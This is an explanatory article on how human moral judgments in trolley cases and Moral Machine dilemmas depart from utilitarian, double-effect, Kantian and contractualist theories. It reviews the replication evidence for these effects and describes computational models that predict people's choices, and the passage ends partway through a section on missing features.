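# Predicting human moral judgments where they depart from ethical theories

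## What does it mean for a moral judgment to depart from an ethical theory?

A trolley case is a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes, but intervening would kill another person. Philippa Foot devised the original in 1967. Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed many variations, and researchers have since used them to study moral judgment in people and AI systems.

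Two trolley cases come up constantly. In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Yet most people, including many philosophers, accept turning the trolley and reject pushing the man, as Kleingeld (2020) notes in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*.

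A departure is a systematic difference between what people judge and what a stated ethical theory, called the benchmark theory, implies for the same case. The same judgments can fit one benchmark theory and depart from another, so nobody can say that people get the footbridge case right or wrong without first naming the benchmark.

### What four theories imply

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's counting equally. If the bystander intervenes, one person dies, and if she does not, five do, so intervening saves four lives on balance. Provided that the man's body is certain to stop the trolley and that pushing him has no other significant effects, such as panic or copycats, act utilitarianism requires her to push him rather than merely permitting it.

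The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Its central idea is that an agent may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that she may not cause as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four conditions that Joseph Mangan drew up in 1949. The act must itself be good or neutral. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not produce the good one. The reason for accepting the bad effect must be serious enough in proportion to it. Turning the trolley in the switch case meets all four conditions. The one person's death contributes nothing to the rescue, and the five would still live if he jumped clear. Pushing the man fails because the trolley hitting him is what saves the five.

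This derivation is not conclusive, because one could insist that the pusher intends only for the man's body to block the track and merely foresees his death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the encyclopedia's entry it has no clear resolution. The usual reply is to count the collision itself as the intended harm.

Thomson's loop case is a more serious problem for the doctrine. The side track loops back to the main line, so the diverted trolley would return and kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Thomson (1985) held in *The Trolley Problem* that the bystander may still turn the trolley, since a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. But the five survive only if the trolley hits the one, as in the footbridge case. If the bystander intends that collision, turning the trolley is impermissible under the doctrine, and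 Thomson's judgment counts against it.

Frances Kamm tried to save the doctrine's core by distinguishing what someone does *in order that* an effect should occur from what she does *because* it will occur. In her example, the hosts of a party would not throw it if they had to clean up alone, but they expect grateful guests to help. They throw it because the guests will feel indebted, though not in order to make them feel indebted. Kamm argued that the bystander in the loop case likewise acts because the one will be hit, not in order to hit him. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, finds the parallel strained because it works only if the bystander aims to stop the trolley from reaching the five from the front and treats its return from behind as a separate problem. Nobody plausibly has that aim, since the bystander wants to keep the five from being hit from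 either side.

Kantian deontology reaches similar verdicts from a different starting point, Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means. On Kleingeld's account, an agent violates it when she uses someone for her own ends without making that use conditional on the person's actual consent. The man on the footbridge has not consented to being used to stop the trolley, so pushing him violates the prohibition. In the switch case, the one person plays no part in the bystander's plan, which would go better without him. This prohibition therefore doesn't rule out turning the trolley, though that alone doesn't make turning it permissible.

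In the loop case, Kleingeld's answer depends on the agent's reasoning, which she illustrates with two imagined bystanders. Tili is willing to use people without their consent to save a larger number, and she turns the trolley so that the heavy man's body will stop it. Manuela refuses on principle to use anyone that way. She turns the trolley because one person will die if she does and five will die if she doesn't. Both make the same movement with the same result, but only Tili uses the man merely as a means. Other Kantians are stricter. Samuel Kerstein, for example, holds that turning the trolley in the loop case is simply wrong.

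In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Individuals can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so five people cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* discusses how numbers can still matter, using the example of a lifeguard who can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one, but not both. If she tosses a coin, each of the five can complain that she is acting as though he were not there, because one swimmer's claim on each side cancels out and his own remains. By this reasoning, she should save the five, even though their complaints are never combined.

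Scanlon's contractualism is harder to apply to killing than to rescuing. Scanlon finds it permissible to turn the trolley in both the switch and loop cases, because he denies that an agent's intentions bear directly on whether an act is permissible. For the footbridge case, the natural guide is his discussion of surgeons. Prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that let doctors withhold treatment in order to harvest organs, and people who cross bridges could presumably reject a principle that let strangers throw them off. But the person on the side track can also object to a principle that lets strangers kill him, so a contractualist still needs to explain why his objection fails when that of the man on the bridge succeeds. Scanlon was not satisfied with his treatment of numbers, and *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes his later remark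 that he "was under no illusion" of having solved the problem.

| Benchmark theory | Switch case | Footbridge case | Loop case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Doctrine of double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible, unless Kamm's revision works |
| Kantian prohibition on using people merely as means | Not ruled out | Impermissible | Depends on the agent's reasoning (Kleingeld); impermissible (Kerstein) |
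| Scanlon's contractualism | Permissible | Impermissible, by analogy with the surgeon | Permissible in Scanlon's view, though his theory does not depend on it |

Suppose a person accepts turning the trolley in the switch case, refuses to push the man in the footbridge case, and accepts turning the trolley in the loop case. Her judgments depart from act utilitarianism only in the footbridge case, and from the unrevised doctrine of double effect only in the loop case. They match Scanlon's own verdicts in all three cases.

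Whether a judgment counts as a departure also depends on how the verdict is worded. In 1985 Thomson thought that the bystander at the switch may turn the trolley but need not. A survey that asked only whether turning it is permissible would have recorded her as agreeing with the utilitarian, even though she denied the utilitarian's claim that the bystander must turn it. The benchmark can also change. In 2008 Thomson reversed herself and argued that the bystander must not turn the trolley. By that standard, the popular judgment that the bystander may turn it is a departure, though nearly everyone had treated it as settled.

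### Two kinds of departure

In all these examples people depart from one theory by siding with another. Someone who refuses to push the man contradicts act utilitarianism, but a Kantian will say that she has noticed something the utilitarian leaves out. Such departures are *contested*, meaning that whether they are errors depends on which theory is correct, or on whether any is. Thomson even gave up the doctrine of double effect because it clashed with a judgment about the loop case.

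Other departures, called *framing* departures, don't reflect any theory. People sometimes answer differently when the only change is to the wording of a case, the order in which they read several cases, or the answer already ticked on the form. Each theory in the table bases its verdict on facts about the case, such as how many people die, what the agent intends, whom she uses, and what those affected could object to. These facts don't include whether the reader saw the footbridge case five minutes earlier. If someone accepts an act under one description and rejects it under an equivalent one, at least one of her answers is wrong under any of these theories, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

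It takes some care to tell the two kinds apart. Changing the default on a form seems to affect only presentation, but changing the default inside a story may turn an action into an omission, and many moral theories treat killing as worse than letting die. A single case can also show both kinds. Philosophers disagree about the loop case on principle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Liao and co-authors argued in 2012 that intuitions about it vary considerably with the context in which people encounter it. They concluded that theorists should not rely much on those intuitions, and this caution also applies to Thomson's argument from the case.

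The doctrine of double effect raises a further complication, because applying it means deciding what an agent intended. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people would say that he intended the workman's death, but would not say this of the bystander who turns the same trolley to save five people. Disapproval seems to affect how people describe the act. When it does, the doctrine may match their verdicts because they have already described the agent's intention in a way that fits those verdicts.

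Researchers find out which feature of a case drives a judgment by using a contrast, the difference in judgment between two cases that match except for one feature. The switch and footbridge cases make a poor contrast because they differ in whether the death is a means, whether the agent touches the victim, and whether she moves the threat or the person. Thomson tried to separate some of these features by supposing that the bystander need only wobble the handrail the man is leaning on. She thought this was no better than shoving him.

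*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to fill in a template for each of 50 stories. The template varied three features: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. This gave eight versions of each story and 400 items in all. In one story, an architect renovates a park, and the residents temporarily lose the use of it. When 100 people rated a selection of the milder items, they found harm somewhat less permissible as a means than as a side effect, and the difference between avoidable and unavoidable harm was more than twice as large. The paper reports no clear difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Losing the use of a park is much less serious than a death, so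 these results bear only loosely on the trolley cases, but the design isolates single features, which the original pair of trolley cases cannot do.

### What people judge, what a model predicts, and what is right

Experiments of this sort establish what people judge. Researchers can test whether an AI system predicts those judgments accurately by comparing its output with people's answers. Whether pushing the man is wrong is an ethical question, which neither a survey nor an accuracy score can settle. A system that predicts widespread disapproval of the push can be perfectly accurate even if act utilitarianism is true and the bystander ought to push.

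The distinction blurs easily with language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fränken and colleagues write that these models acquire their moral sense implicitly, from the training data and the way developers optimise them. Most models the public uses have also gone through chat fine-tuning, which uses examples and ratings of good answers to turn a model of raw text into an assistant. When such an assistant says that pushing the man is wrong, its answer might reflect what most people say, what the raters liked to read, or something closer to its own verdict, and the wording would be the same in each case.

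It matters more for a value learner, an AI system that infers what to aim at from human judgments, choices or feedback, because its predictions affect what it does. The encyclopedia's entry on double effect uses self-driving cars as an example. The bystander at the switch has no special duty to anyone on the tracks, but a car may have a duty to its passengers, and pedestrians have not accepted the risks that drivers have. These differences matter because a designer might treat the popular verdict on the switch case as a precedent for swerving away from the larger group. The entry also expresses doubt that judgments about a case with so little detail are reliable enough to apply to self-driving cars.

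Suppose, though, that the learner has exactly the right cases to learn from. A difficulty remains, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Let *p* be the share of people who approve of an act, and let *q* be the learner's estimate of the chance that a given person will approve. A common training penalty, averaged over many answers, is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative of the penalty with respect to *q* to zero gives *q* = *p*, so the learner does best by predicting exactly the share of people who approve. The formula has no term for whether the act is right. If approval is high for the switch case and low for the footbridge case, the learner minimizes its penalty by reproducing the whole gap, whether the gap reflects a sound objection to using people or only a dislike of physical contact.

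The same applies to departures caused by framing. If 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under an equivalent one, a learner that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 receives an average penalty of about 0.673 (in natural logarithms). One that ignores the wording and predicts 0.5 both times receives 0.693. Training would therefore favour the inconsistent learner, although every theory in the table rules out the inconsistency.

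A designer who wanted to correct this could start with the framing departures, for instance by averaging answers over equivalent wordings, without taking sides between the theories. Correcting a contested departure requires taking a side. A designer who trains a system to stop refusing to push the person off the footbridge assumes that the utilitarian is right about that case, and one who leaves the refusal in is betting that there is a good reason for it. Human verdicts alone cannot settle the choice, because the same answers are compatible with different accounts of what people value and where they go wrong.

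## Which departures are well established in people?

Some famous findings in moral psychology shrank or disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiment, so it is worth checking that a departure exists before training a model to predict it or to stop reproducing it. Most of the effects relevant here have been in the same direction when repeated, but their sizes vary a good deal with who answers and how the question is asked. A percentage from a single study is therefore a poor target for a model.

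Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Some meta-analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same.

### The trolley asymmetry

The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also had a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 70,000 visitors, with at least 200 from each country. Every visitor saw all three cases in random order and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to divert the trolley in the switch case, 72% chose to divert it in the loop case, and 51% chose to push the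 man in the footbridge case, so the trolley asymmetry (switch minus footbridge) was 30 percentage points. Approval fell from switch to loop to footbridge in all 42 countries.

The visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues note that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen in recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990, so the sample's youth may be one reason half of it would push.

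Many Labs 2, a 2018 project led by Richard Klein, had laboratories in many countries rerun published experiments with shared materials. Among about 6,800 people, 71% called the switch permissible and only 17% said the same of the push. A model that predicts 50% approval for the push would therefore be about right for the Moral Machine's visitors but far too high for the people in Many Labs 2. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the wording, since asking whether an act is "permissible" is not the same as asking whether someone "should" do it.

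The difference between the switch and loop cases is smaller and harder to detect. Many Labs 2 collected answers to all three cases in 19 countries, and in only 11 was support for diverting the trolley higher in the switch case than in the loop case by a statistically significant margin. Six more countries leaned the same way, and the two that leaned the other way had samples of around 40 people per case. Still, 72% of the Moral Machine's visitors diverted the trolley in the loop case, so most people depart there from the unrevised doctrine of double effect.

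Countries differ more in how readily people accept a sacrifice than in how people rank the cases. American visitors to the Moral Machine accepted it much more often than Chinese or Japanese visitors in all three cases. Awad and colleagues linked this to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. It correlated at 0.67 with approval in the switch case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. They argue that endorsing a sacrifice makes someone look less trustworthy, which is more damaging where friends are hard to replace. However, the pattern came mostly from the Asian countries, and a correlation between countries cannot establish the cause. Low approval also does not seem to be the general rule outside industrial societies, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of utilitarian answers among a horticultural population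 in Nicaragua.

High approval in the switch case also looks more utilitarian than it is, because most surveys ask whether the bystander may divert the trolley, not whether she must. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* compared five versions of the case. Agreement was second lowest when people were asked whether throwing the switch was required. It was lowest when the trolley was heading for one workman and could be diverted onto another, which a utilitarian would not object to, since one person dies either way.

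### What produces the gap

Researchers have separately varied the differences between the switch and footbridge cases to find out which ones matter. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) used pairs of matched stories to test three principles, which hold that harm is worse when it is caused by action rather than omission, as a means rather than a side effect, and with physical contact rather than without it. People's judgments followed all three. When asked to explain their judgments, people generally cited the principles about action and contact but not the one about means, so predictions based on their stated reasons would miss the effect of that principle.

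In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) argued that personal force was a better description than contact. An agent uses personal force when their own muscles generate the force that directly strikes the victim. Pushing a man with a pole involves personal force but not touch, and dropping him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch involves neither. The researchers separated personal force from both touch and closeness, and found that its effect depended entirely on whether the agent intended the harm as a means. In one version, the agent accidentally knocks someone off the bridge while running to reach a switch. The British Psychological Society reported that student participants judged this less harshly than a deliberate push, although both involve personal force.

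*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of whether this holds outside the United States. It reports a preregistered analysis of answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 9. In every cluster, they rated dropping the man by a switch as more acceptable than pushing him with a pole, with a *d* of 0.29 in the Western countries, 0.51 in the Southern and 0.38 in the Eastern. Whether the death was a means mattered most in the West, where the difference between the ordinary switch case and the trapdoor version had a *d* of 0.70, compared with 0.64 in the South and 0.41 in the East.

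Greene and colleagues' claim that personal force matters more when the death is a means had less consistent support across clusters. In the Western cluster, personal force lowered ratings by about 1.2 points more in that case than when the death was a side effect. The Southern result fell just short of the threshold for strong evidence, and the Eastern result was inconclusive. Bago and colleagues had wanted 1,800 people in each cluster but got 690 in the South and 323 in the East, so the effect may exist there but be too small for these samples to detect. They found no evidence that touching the victim matters beyond the effect of personal force.

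The main analysis also excluded 80.6% of participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas and others because they failed attention checks. That proportion is worrying, but the separate effects of force and intention remained in all three clusters when everyone was included. Everyone also answered a version with the same structure in which people are on a speedboat or drowning in the sea. Both effects reappeared, so they do not depend on trolleys. The combined effect of force and intention was smaller in the speedboat version, and the evidence for it was strong only in the Western cluster.

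Results are similar with other stories. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research and found that judgments varied with personal force, intention, who benefits from the sacrifice and whether the death was avoidable. The psychological explanation is less settled. Personal force might strengthen people's resistance to doing harm or reduce the weight they give to the lives saved, and *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* points out that the usual ratings cannot distinguish these two effects.

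Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees to rate acts from 1, extremely morally good, to 7, extremely morally bad. Pushing someone in front of a runaway boxcar averaged 5.3, dropping someone in front of it with a lever 4.5, and diverting it onto a side track 3.7. Replacing the push with the lever drop therefore removed about half of the difference between pushing and diverting. The doctrine of double effect and the Kantian prohibition on using people merely as means both treat the push and the drop alike, so each can explain at most the remaining half, between dropping and diverting. The section "Are the departures mistakes or moral evidence?" covers whether the half between pushing and dropping discredits people's rejection of the push.

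### Omission bias

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron introduced the standard test in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In their best-known story, a tennis player called John has dinner with a stronger rival the night before a match, and knows that the rival is allergic to an ingredient in one of the salad dressings. In one ending John recommends that dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the rival orders it. John wants the same thing and the rival falls ill in both endings, yet participants often judged the recommendation worse. Those who did also tended to think that John's silence had not caused the illness. Jamison, Yay and Feldman later repeated the experiment in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, with a separate group for each ending, and found a difference in judged immorality of a little under half a standard deviation.

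People may also prefer inaction when they make the choice themselves. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Baron described a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself be fatal. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many participants set a lower limit. This preference is harder to defend than the one in the footbridge case, because the same child faces both risks and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. The finding is also more disputed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that the question format in such studies exaggerated the reluctance, and Baron and Ritov defended their finding the following year.

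The average asymmetry between judgments of action and inaction is moderate, but its size is uncertain. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2021), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and estimated *g* at 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The asymmetry was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. Their tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, gave conflicting results. An earlier summary by Yeung, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also drew on 21 samples and estimated the effect at 0.80 or 0.74, depending on the statistical model. Because the choice of analysis can nearly double the estimate, it would be unwise to require a predictive model to match the effect size precisely.

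Whether people show omission bias also depends on the story. Fränken and colleagues found no clear omission bias in the milder stories they tested, though averaging over many dissimilar stories may hide a strong effect in a few.

### The side-effect effect

The side-effect effect concerns judgments about whether an agent acted intentionally, rather than whether the act was right or wrong. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. Half read a version in which a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and wants as much profit as he can make. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other half read a version in which the programme helps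 the environment.

In both versions, the chairman foresees the effect on the environment and doesn't care about it. Yet 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. A second story, about a lieutenant sending his soldiers up a hill, gave a similar result. Few effects in psychology are as large or have replicated as easily. Many Labs 2 repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 people and found a *d* of about 1.75, even larger than in the original.

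The effect is not universal, however. Philippe Rochat and colleagues tested people from eight cultures in *Variations in Judgments of Intentional Action and Moral Evaluation Across Eight Cultures* (2017). In rural Samoa and Vanuatu the pattern reversed, and people were more willing to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one. Follow-up experiments pointed to the chairman's social status as a possible reason.

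This does not affect act utilitarianism, which assesses the chairman's decision by its consequences, whatever people call it. It is a problem for the doctrine of double effect, the same one as in the earlier wildflower and workman examples. Strictly, people here depart from the doctrine's assumption that intention can be settled independently, not from one of its verdicts.

### Insensitivity to numbers

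Act utilitarianism holds that, other things being equal, saving ten times as many lives is ten times as good. The value people place on saving lives often grows far more slowly than the number saved. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

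The finding is famous, but it is weaker evidence than the others for a departure in moral judgment, because respondents gave an amount of money rather than a judgment about right and wrong. They may also have been expressing support for wildlife in general. In some surveys, economists have found that people do pay more for larger benefits. People do not ignore numbers altogether. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, agreement with diverting the trolley was lowest when one workman would die either way. People are probably least sensitive to a number when they have no other number to compare it with.

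### Order and wording

Each effect so far could reflect a moral distinction that somebody defends. But order effects are framing departures, so none of the four theories justifies them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral scenarios in different orders. The scenarios covered double effect, action and omission, and moral luck, where identical conduct happens to turn out well or badly. Order shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

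Their 2015 study gave philosophers a better chance to resist order effects. Of the 1,418 academics, 497 had graduate degrees in philosophy, and 77% of those already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect. Diverting the boxcar had an average rating of 3.2 when it came first, on the good side of the neutral midpoint of 4, and 4.2, slightly bad, when it followed a push or a drop (*d* = 0.62). The push's average rating changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Judging the push first seems to make diverting the boxcar look worse, with little effect in the other direction.

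The order also affected how many people treated the cases as equivalent. When the diversion came first, 24% of respondents rated it the same as the push, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share giving equal ratings (counting the drop as well as the push) rose from 26% to 56%. The shift was smaller among other philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance. Half of the participants were told to reflect and consider variants of each case, and had a compulsory pause. They took about twice as long, but the order swayed them just as easily.

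Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether wording alone changes people's choices. In their scenario, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless something is done. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. They described the same two programmes either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options mentioned lives saved, and 79% when they mentioned deaths. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

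David Mandel has suggested that people hear "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", in which case their preferences would make sense. But experts on framing presumably know that the numbers are exact, and they showed the effect too. People's answers to the second problem also drifted towards the choice they had made in the first, whereas on Mandel's account only the wording should have mattered.

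These results weaken the expertise defence, the idea that trained philosophers' judgments about cases are steadier than the public's. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later experiments have confirmed the finding. However, only 2% of the academics rated diverting the boxcar as worse than pushing or dropping someone, so order changed the size of the gap between the ratings but rarely its direction. An earlier result also failed to replicate. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable difference.

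Some framing effects are smaller than the one in the disease problem. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments that described the same options in positive or negative terms. The average *d* was 0.50, falling to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

In the table below, an effect survives rewording if it reappears when a different story or phrasing keeps the morally relevant facts.

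| Effect | Size | Robustness | Cultural variation | Theories it departs from | Survives rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley asymmetry | 30 points among Awad and colleagues' visitors; 54 in Many Labs 2 | Very strong | Same direction in all 42 countries; approval levels vary widely | Act utilitarianism, in the footbridge case | Yes; force and intention also matter in the speedboat stories |
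| Omission bias | *g* = 0.45 (0.14 to 0.77) | Moderate; possible publication bias | Poorly mapped | Act utilitarianism | Often, but not in every set of stories |
| Side-effect effect | 82% against 23%; *d* of about 1.75 in Many Labs 2 | Very strong in the chairman case | Reversed in rural Samoa and Vanuatu | None directly; it undermines the way double effect identifies intentions | Yes, with the lieutenant story |
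| Insensitivity to numbers | $80, $78 and $88 for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds | Disputed | Poorly mapped | Act utilitarianism | Uncertain; people do respond to numbers in trolley cases |
| Order effects | *d* = 0.62 for the switch case, 0.18 for the push | Strong for the switch case, even among ethicists | Poorly mapped; 98% of the 2015 sample was American | All four | Found in several kinds of scenario |
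| Save/die framing | 47 points among philosophers; *d* = 0.22 across moral framing studies after correction | Strong in the disease problem, small on average | Poorly mapped | All four | No; the choice changes with the wording |

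## How well can people's choices in the Moral Machine be predicted?

The 70,000 visitors in the previous section answered trolley cases in a side mode of the Moral Machine. In the website's main game, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one group of characters if it stays in its lane and another if it swerves. Visitors see both outcomes as pictures and click on the one they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

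Each group has between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters, including babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. The dilemmas vary nine attributes. Six concern the characters: their species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether saving a group requires the car to swerve, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and two focus on each of the six character attributes. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

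A preference for inaction is one of the departures this design can reveal, because one option is always to stay in the lane. The design cannot reveal the difference in how people judge the switch and footbridge cases, because the car never uses one person's body to save another.

### From clicks to preferences

Awad and colleagues summarised the choices with a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For age, it is the probability that respondents spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over the other features that vary between scenarios.

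Suppose that 200 people each choose between a girl and an elderly woman. For 100 of them, the girl is crossing legally and the woman is crossing on red, and 90 spare the girl. For the other 100, the woman is crossing legally and the girl is crossing on red, and 60 spare the girl. The girl survives 150 times out of 200 and the woman 50, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The person crossing legally survives 90 times in the first group and 40 in the second, or 130 times in all, so the effect of legality is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

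In the real data, people spared the young in roughly three out of four choices between young and old, an effect of 0.49. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more characters over fewer. People also had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

The simplest benchmark is to count human lives and be indifferent when the numbers are equal. Under this benchmark, the preferences for the young, the fit, women, high-status characters and people crossing legally are all departures. Some of them shrink if we count years of life instead. A utilitarian would then have a reason to save a child over an older adult, but she would need another argument for saving an executive over a homeless man.

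The 2017 rules of a German government commission on automated driving are another benchmark. Awad and colleagues summarise them as putting human life above animal life, leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and prohibiting any distinction based on personal features such as age. The public's preference for sparing humans over pets agrees with these rules, but its preference for sparing the young contradicts the ban on distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues did not think that policymakers had to follow the public on this, but they warned that a government that gives children no special status should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

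The strength of these preferences varied between regions. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere. Individual characteristics had little effect. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered a survey about themselves, no two groups divided by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion had opposite preferences.

### Predicting one person's next answer

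An average effect is not much use for predicting what a particular visitor will choose next. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model for this. It translates the characters into abstract features such as "old", "female" or "doctor", so that two old men and an old woman count as three units of "old". Each person gives every feature a weight. The model adds up the weighted features of the outcome if the car swerves and subtracts the total for staying in the lane. It then turns the difference, *U*, into a probability:

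P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)).

The probability is 0.5 when the person considers the two outcomes equally good (*U* = 0), and about 0.88 when *U* is 2.

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate a person's weight for every feature accurately. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, cluster around a shared average. Their hierarchical model estimates the individual weights, the group average and the spread around it together. If someone has not yet faced a dilemma involving a doctor, the model assigns her roughly the group's average weight for doctors until her answers provide better evidence. It also estimates which weights tend to go together, so signs that someone cares about infants can raise its estimate of how much she cares about pregnant women.

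The researchers tested the model on the first 13 answers of 10,000 visitors. They fitted it to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people at a time and predicted the other five. It predicted better than a version in which everyone shared the same weights and one that treated each person in isolation. Its accuracy also rose as they added people, an improvement the isolated version could not match because it didn't use one person's answers to predict another's. In a separate sample of 22,451 American answers, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model put the probability of swerving near 0.5. This suggests that the model's predictions were uncertain in the cases people found hard.

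Noothigattu and colleagues' *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed using a simulated election to decide what a car should do when people's preferences conflict, a question Kim and colleagues did not address. The system learns a model of the voters' preferences in advance. When a car faces a dilemma, the system works out how the voters would rank the available outcomes and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

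The result could depend on the voting rule, and the paper's main theoretical contribution is a condition under which this matters less. Take any ranking that puts outcome *a* above outcome *b*, and exchange the two. If the original ranking always has at least as many supporters as the exchanged one, *a* swap-dominates *b*. Suppose 100 voters rank three outcomes as follows:

| Ranking with *a* above *b* | Voters | Same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged | Voters |
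|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 30 | *b*, *a*, *c* | 20 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 15 | *b*, *c*, *a* | 10 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 15 | *c*, *b*, *a* | 10 |

Here *a* swap-dominates *b*. The paper proves that, under two standard statistical models of preference, most natural voting rules choose an outcome that swap-dominates the others. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) found that the same outcome wins under a simpler standard, where one outcome beats another if a majority prefers it. It left open how to stop voters from misreporting their preferences to sway the result.

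An election of this kind settles disagreements between voters, but the car will still depart from ethical theories where most voters do. If most of them would save an executive rather than a homeless man, the car will too.

### Finding the features a theory leaves out

Kim and colleagues' model also has a limitation that more data would not remove. It adds up features, giving each the same weight in every dilemma. If people blame adults for crossing on red but excuse children, no single weight for crossing on red can capture that. A researcher could add a feature for children crossing on red, but would have to pick out that combination from thousands of possible ones.

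In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a way to search for the missing features. They used about 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

The first model was a simple theory in which each character has a value. A group's total value falls if saving it requires the car to swerve or if its members are crossing illegally. The higher a group's total, the more likely people are to save it. The model has only 22 adjustable numbers, each with a clear meaning.

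Next, they trained a neural network on the same dilemmas. The network had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and no built-in moral theory. With little data, it predicted people's choices less accurately than the simple theory did, but with enough data it became more accurate, so the choices had to contain some regular pattern that the theory missed.

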